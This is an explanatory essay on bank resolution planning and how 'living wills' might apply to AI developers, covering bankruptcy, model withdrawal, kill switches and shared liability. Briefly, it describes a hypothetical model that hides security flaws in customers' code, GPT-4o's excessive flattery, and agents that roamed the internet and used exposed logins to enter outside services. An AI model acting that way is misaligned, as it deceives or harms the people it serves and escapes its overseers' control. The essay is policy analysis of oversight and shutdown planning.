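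If they fail, the largest US banks plan to put only the parent company into bankruptcy while the subsidiaries stay open, a strategy called single point of entry. It depends on the parent having issued long-term bonds that can absorb losses, which regulators require.

Suppose a bank has $500 billion in assets and owes $410 billion to depositors and other creditors. The other $90 billion came from its parent, which raised it by selling $50 billion of shares and $40 billion of long-term bonds. The bank then loses $60 billion. The parent goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose everything, and its bondholders swap their bonds for ownership of the bank. The bank now has $440 billion in assets, $30 billion more than it owes. The bondholders have lost $10 billion, but the depositors have lost nothing and the bank stays open.

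In Switzerland and the European Union, officials can convert the bonds themselves without waiting for a bankruptcy, which is called a bail-in.

Large American banks also write a separate plan for the insured bank itself. Travis Hill, who heads the FDIC, explains in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025) that this plan assumes the FDIC takes over, and that it deals more with the practical work of running or selling a failed bank.

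### The rejections of 2016

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the parents' plans together. If they jointly decide that a plan isn't credible, the bank has to fix it by a deadline. If the bank doesn't, they can make it hold more capital or cash or limit its growth. If it still hasn't fixed the plan after two more years, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. JPMorgan, for example, had no adequate way to estimate how much cash each important subsidiary would need in a failure. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's. Those two rejections had no legal effect because the law requires both agencies to agree. Of the eight largest banks, only Citigroup avoided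 a rejection from either agency.

The five banks had until October to correct the faults, and four did. The agencies decided in December that Wells Fargo hadn't, and barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies. Wells Fargo then submitted a better plan, and the agencies lifted the ban the following April. The threat of a penalty got banks to improve their plans. It is harder to know whether the plans would work, because no giant American bank has failed since the banks wrote them.

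### What happened in 2023

The 2023 bank failures tested only parts of the system. Silicon Valley Bank's parent was too small to need a plan under section 165(d). The bank itself had filed its first plan with the FDIC in December 2022, three months before a run caused it to fail.

The FDIC couldn't sell the bank over the first weekend, so it moved the business into a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the FDIC runs until it finds a buyer. First Citizens bought most of it 16 days after the failure. Hill compares a bridge bank to a melting ice cube, because customers and staff keep leaving while officials look for a buyer. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature both lost deposits and value this way.

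The failures also required a lot of cash. The FDIC took on $273 billion that the three failed American banks had borrowed from the Federal Reserve, and needed nearly nine months to repay it. Hill calculates that the penalty interest alone cost the deposit insurance fund about $1 billion.

Living wills were meant for banks like Credit Suisse. Swiss officials had prepared to convert its bonds into shares, but in March 2023 they arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead. The government offered to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses, and the central bank provided large emergency loans. Officials also wiped out about 16 billion francs of a riskier kind of bond, a decision that a Swiss court ruled unlawful in October 2025.

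American law was one obstacle to a bail-in. US investors held some of the bonds, and giving them new shares normally requires registering the shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission or finding an exemption. According to Hill, the commission's staff warned of legal challenges. Officials can't rely on a bail-in strategy unless they are sure that converting bonds to shares is legal. Swiss officials had spent years on the plan but chose something else when they had one weekend to decide, although this doesn't prove that the conversion would have failed.

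### Shorter plans since 2025

Hill concluded from the 2023 bank failures that the FDIC should prepare mainly to sell a large regional bank over a weekend. In April 2025, the FDIC stopped requiring banks to build their plans around a bridge bank. It also dropped the test of whether a plan was credible and much of the speculation about how a bank might fail. It kept the requirement that a bank be able to quickly set up a virtual data room, a secure website where possible buyers can inspect its loans, deposits and contracts.

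In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to go further. *US FDIC proposes easing of bank resolution plan requirements* (Roland, 2026) reports that the proposal would raise the asset threshold for filing plans from $50 billion to $100 billion. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) adds that it would remove more than half of the required contents and that the public would no longer see any part of the plans. Banks would file every three years, according to KPMG's *Resolution Submissions* (2026), and the FDIC would lose the enforcement powers that came with the credibility test. Freshfields notes that the proposal doesn't change the parent companies' plans under section 165(d), though Hill expects to reconsider parts of those too, according to *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*.

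Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC and sits on the FDIC's board, wants even less planning. In *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he dismisses resolution planning as a "compliance exercise" and argues that the FDIC should rebuild its own ability to handle a failure. That is a reasonable priority, since a plan is useless if nobody can carry it out. But the FDIC had been losing the staff who handle failed banks while resolution plans were also shrinking.

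Reviews of the parents' plans have also become gentler. The FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026) states that the agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones. In September they published letters to another 15 banks. *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies saw "significant uncertainty" about whether American Express's plan would work but issued no formal deficiency to any of the 15. Since 2016, banks may have got much better at planning and regulators may have become easier to satisfy, but the letters don't show how much each change contributed.

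### An AI company's first weekend without money

An AI version of the living will would have to deal with two problems that proposals often merge. A developer might run out of money, or a wealthy developer might have a model that is too dangerous to keep running. A bank writes a living will in case the bank itself fails, but Mehta translates living wills into "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans", which deal with dangerous models. The two problems need different plans because customers of a bankrupt developer usually need its model to keep running, while a plan for a dangerous model has to stop it.

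None of the leading developers looks close to bankruptcy. But developers commit money to chips and data centres long before they know what customers will pay, so a smaller one could fail quickly if investors lost confidence.

Suppose the imaginary developer Halden files for bankruptcy on a Friday evening with $30 million in cash. It has been spending $6 million a day on training and research, $2.5 million on serving customers and $0.5 million on guarding its weights. Its lender has a claim on its customers' payments, so Halden can't spend those without permission from the lender or the court.

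| What Halden keeps running | Cost per day | How long the cash lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $9 million | 3.3 days |
| Customer service and security | $3 million | 10 days |
| Security only | $0.5 million | 60 days |

If Halden stops training on Friday night, it has until the weekend after next to find a buyer. If its managers instead spend the first three days arguing about what to switch off, it will have $3 million left on Monday evening. A plan could settle in advance what to switch off.

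In bankruptcy, Halden's managers would normally stay in charge under a court's supervision. Lenders couldn't simply take the weights, because bankruptcy stops them from seizing a company's property. However, the weights are stored on a cloud company's computers, and the few engineers who can move them would have just learned that their shares are worthless. Some would look for new jobs, and one might copy the weights before leaving. The plan should identify everyone with access and set aside money to keep the security staff.

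The cloud company generally can't cancel its contract just because Halden is bankrupt, but it doesn't have to supply computing on credit. A new lender might cover the bills, since courts often let such lenders be repaid before earlier ones. But the lender has little reason to pay for more security than it needs to protect a sale, because if the weights leak and a criminal uses them, other people will bear most of the harm.

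American law lets a company keep using software it has licensed from a bankrupt supplier, but this doesn't help a hospital that uses Halden's model over the internet and has no copy of it. The hospital would have to switch to a rival, which may not have room. Suppose Halden and four rivals each serve a fifth of the demand and use 90 percent of their computing power. If Halden's computers shut down, the rivals could serve only about 44 percent of its demand. The plan should therefore list the customers whose loss of service could endanger people, and include an arrangement with a rival to take them first.

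The bankruptcy court could approve the sale of almost anything Halden owns, including the weights, the training code and the chips. It would mostly consider how much creditors would get. Courts can act fast when an asset is losing value. Lehman's bankruptcy judge approved the sale of its main American business to Barclays within five days of the filing.

The US government can block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but it has no similar process for an American buyer that plans to dismiss the safety team. A buyer that had never trained a frontier model might fall outside California's law, which covers the companies that train them. The safest buyer might be another leading developer, which would already have good security, but then even fewer companies would control the most capable models.

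Bankruptcy courts sometimes consider more than the price when a company is sold. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, it held the DNA data of about 15 million people. The court appointed an independent privacy ombudsman to examine the sale, and a non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought the business for $305 million. A law could similarly require an AI supervisor to report on each bidder for a model's weights, and let the supervisor veto any bidder that couldn't protect them.

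The supervisor could also require Halden to set aside money in advance for guarding the weights. Guarding them for 180 days would cost $90 million at the rate in the table. If a separate trust held the money, Halden's creditors couldn't claim it. American nuclear power companies already have to set aside money for dismantling their reactors, so that a bankrupt owner can't leave the public with the bill.

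### Withdrawing a model from a healthy company

Now suppose Halden has plenty of money but discovers that its main model sometimes hides security flaws in the code it writes for customers. Halden can stop the model from answering new requests, but the flawed code stays in the customers' systems. Halden has to work out which customers received the code, warn them without alerting hackers, and help them find the flaws. Its own staff may also use the model to review code and investigate incidents, so switching it off would disable tools they need that day.

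Withdrawal is easiest when a company can go back to an older model. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and began restoring the previous version about three days after the update's release. Computing power is also less of a problem than in a bankruptcy, because the chips that ran the withdrawn model can run its predecessor. But the predecessor may have the same fault, especially if the company trained both in similar ways, so the plan should include testing it before customers move back.

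Some users will resist even a harmless model replacement. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many people complained that they had lost a companion or a working method, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. A company that reverses a retirement under pressure from users might also hesitate to withdraw a model for safety reasons. If the dangerous model brings in 70 percent of the company's revenue, a long withdrawal could bankrupt it. A supervisor who knew that might delay ordering the withdrawal, just as the Comptroller hesitated to close banks in the 1860s.

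Halden also has to find every copy of the model. The weights may be in several of its own data centres, on the computers of cloud companies that resell the model, and in backups. Researchers may have made altered versions for experiments, and a government customer may run a copy on a closed network that Halden can't reach. The plan needs to list each copy and the people who can disable it.

Deleting everything would be a mistake, because investigators need the model to find out what went wrong. Halden could keep one encrypted copy offline. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping them would help researchers, but if Anthropic failed, an administrator would inherit a collection of old models to guard.

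None of this works once a developer has published the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded them and could pass them on. A developer can ask large hosting sites to stop distributing a dangerous model, and cloud companies can refuse to run it. These measures inconvenience ordinary users more than criminals, who can use their own computers. A developer has full control of the risk only when deciding whether to publish, so a withdrawal plan for an open model has to be mostly a review before release.

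### What developers have promised

Most leading developers have safety frameworks that describe when they would delay or stop work on a model. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind firmly promise in their policies to hold back a model without the required safeguards, and specify who decides. But Mengesha argues that the policies focus on preventing harm and include little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would work together if prevention failed.

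Chinese emergency law divides a crisis into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) matches the core of developers' safety frameworks to the first two. A living will would belong mainly to response and recovery. China has at least issued guidelines for those phases, which call on AI companies to prepare response measures for incidents at four levels of severity.

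Anthropic has also weakened its promises to stop. Mehta writes that the company's early policies committed it to pause in certain conditions, but that its February 2026 rewrite replaced these commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. A roadmap describes what a company intends to do and a risk report explains what it thinks the dangers are, but neither obliges it to stop. The old commitments were of limited use to a supervisor because Anthropic could rewrite them at any time, but outsiders could at least have pointed out if the company broke them.

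Other frameworks are often too vague for a company to violate. Stelling (2025) reviewed twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that a company adopting every best practice its peers already use would score 51 percent, almost three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth".

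OpenAI has gone further than a written promise. Its central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is useful, but someone must first give the order. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents roamed the internet for four days during the July attack. Noticing the problem and deciding to act sooner would have saved far more time than a faster switch.

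The agents also used exposed logins to get into at least four outside services. Stopping a model doesn't cancel a stolen login or remove a program it has left on someone else's computer. A halt plan should therefore list everything an agent could have reached, and the owners of those systems should learn within hours that they need to check them.

In August 2026 OpenAI did something closer to a real withdrawal. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79*, it paused internal uses of its Astra model that didn't meet new security standards, after finding that the model might have reached the "critical" level of cyber ability. The pause was fairly easy because the public didn't depend on Astra yet. Withdrawing a model that runs hospital software would be much harder, and no leading developer has had to do that for safety reasons.

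### Who would carry out the plan

A bank's living will assumes that someone will take over with the power and money to use it. When an American bank fails, the FDIC becomes its receiver. It can dismiss the managers, cancel contracts, move deposits to another bank and sell the business over a weekend, all without a judge's approval. It has an insurance fund, and in 2023 $273 billion in Federal Reserve loans to the failed banks gave it more time. If a giant bank's parent company fails, Dodd-Frank also lets the government put the parent into FDIC receivership instead of bankruptcy, and the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to pay for it.

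No agency has comparable power over a failed AI developer. A bankruptcy judge knows how to rank creditors but not how to tell whether a bidder can protect model weights. A safety agency might know, but it couldn't pay Halden's cloud bill. Gould's complaint that banks spend too much on plans and the FDIC too little on readiness applies even more strongly to AI, because a supervisor might spend years grading living wills that nobody had the authority to carry out.

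Governments can create receivers for industries other than banking. In Britain, a special administrator can run a failed energy company to keep customers supplied, and the government can lend it money. The energy supplier Bulb had about 1.5 million customers when it failed in November 2021. An administrator kept it running for 13 months until another supplier took it over.

An AI administrator would need narrower powers than the FDIC. It should be able to take custody of the weights, keep the security staff, stop training, and reject an unsafe buyer. It should also be able to close the service gradually while important customers move elsewhere. The same office could supervise the withdrawal of a dangerous model by a solvent company, but the law would need a different trigger for that, because the decision to switch off a model should depend on how dangerous it is, not on the company's finances.

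The supervisor should test whether companies can do what their plans describe. Hill gives the example of a bank's list of key employees. The list in the plan soon goes out of date, so it is more useful to check whether the bank can produce an accurate one on the day it fails. An AI supervisor could phone Halden without warning and give it two hours to locate every copy of a certain model. It could also have Halden switch a model off for an hour at a quiet time and see which unlisted systems stopped working.

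### Escrow, step-in rights and insurance

Until there is a receiver, contracts could help keep services running. Step-in rights let a customer or another company take over a service when the supplier can't provide it. Governments often include them in contracts for privately run roads and hospitals. A health service that relied on Halden could reserve the right to have a rival run Halden's model for it. But the rival would need suitable chips and people who understood the model, and bankruptcy law can stop customers from enforcing a contract term triggered by the supplier's bankruptcy. Legislators would probably have to protect the right explicitly.

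In software escrow, a neutral company stores a copy of a program and gives it to customers if the supplier fails. This suits weights poorly because it creates another copy for thieves to steal. Halden could instead keep an encrypted copy on its own computers and place only the key in escrow. A standard mathematical method can split the key into three parts so that any two recreate it and one part alone reveals nothing about it. If Halden, the supervisor and a court-approved custodian each held a part, the supervisor and custodian could open the copy without Halden's cooperation. Documentation, monitoring software and customer lists are less dangerous to copy, so an ordinary escrow company could hold those.

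Both arrangements deal mainly with bankruptcy and could make a dangerous model harder to withdraw. If twenty customers had the right to run Halden's model without Halden, a supervisor would have to switch it off in twenty more places. The contracts should therefore end those rights as soon as the supervisor orders a withdrawal.

Insurance could cover the operating costs of a developer's last weeks, or harm to other people. Insurers might also require better security before offering a policy. But they usually set prices from records of past losses, and few such records exist for severe AI accidents. They also cap payouts, so a policy could cover Halden's $90 million of safekeeping much more easily than the damage from a pandemic.

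Mengesha's proposal would tie money to action before harm occurs. A public authority would publish a list of possible crises, and AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators would each file a plan for responding to them. A company could lose a bond if the trigger stated in its plan occurred and it didn't act. The bond would give a developer a reason to keep its promise to halt, but also a reason to choose a trigger that is unlikely to occur, so the authority would have to reject such triggers.

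### Making rivals share the bill

A developer that causes a disaster may owe far more than it has. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier developers pay the rest. Friedman takes the idea from the funds that American states use to collect money from surviving insurers and pay the customers of failed ones. Each developer's share would depend on its level of risk, estimated from measures such as its computing power and its revenue from AI.

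Suppose Halden causes $100 billion of damage and can pay only $20 billion. The four other developers would owe the remaining $80 billion in proportion to their risk shares. If those shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they would owe $32 billion, $24 billion, $16 billion and $8 billion. Friedman thinks the prospect of such bills would make developers watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common precautions, perhaps with an exemption from competition law. Developers know more about the technology than officials do, so they might notice a rival's recklessness sooner.

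Nuclear power provides some support for this. American reactor owners must carry about $500 million of insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, they all contribute up to a fixed limit, for a total of about $16 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up a body that inspects and grades every plant. But the owners were probably at least as worried about another accident turning the public against nuclear power as about sharing its costs, so it is hard to attribute the inspections to the shared liability. No accident has yet been expensive enough to trigger the shared payments.

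One objection is that Halden would take more risks if its rivals had to pay for them. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after Halden has used up all its own money. Friedman also worries that this could destroy a company close to an important safety discovery, or send its staff and assets to a worse owner, and so considers letting the payments start earlier in exceptional cases. Such exceptions would give developers a reason to claim that their next discovery was essential, and could repeat the trouble with giant banks, whose creditors expected a rescue because the banks seemed too important to fail.

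The bills could also cause other companies to fail. A rival that suddenly owed $32 billion might go bankrupt too, leaving two sets of weights to guard. Living wills are supposed to prevent this kind of chain reaction. A yearly limit on each company's payments would reduce the danger, but victims would wait longer for their money.

The money would still run out in the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Five companies each worth as much as Anthropic on its first day of trading would together be worth $8.75 trillion, and their shares would probably collapse after an AI disaster on that scale. The scheme also requires a court to find the first company liable, which could take years if nobody could prove where a weapon's design came from.

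Shared liability would be more useful for accidents that cost billions than for catastrophes, and its value would depend heavily on how legislators set each company's share. Under a formula based on computing power and revenue, a careful company would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. The FDIC's June 2026 proposal on insurance premiums has a better idea, an optional discount for banks that show they are ready for an orderly failure. AI developers could similarly earn a smaller share by passing the supervisor's unannounced tests, such as finding every copy of a model within two hours.
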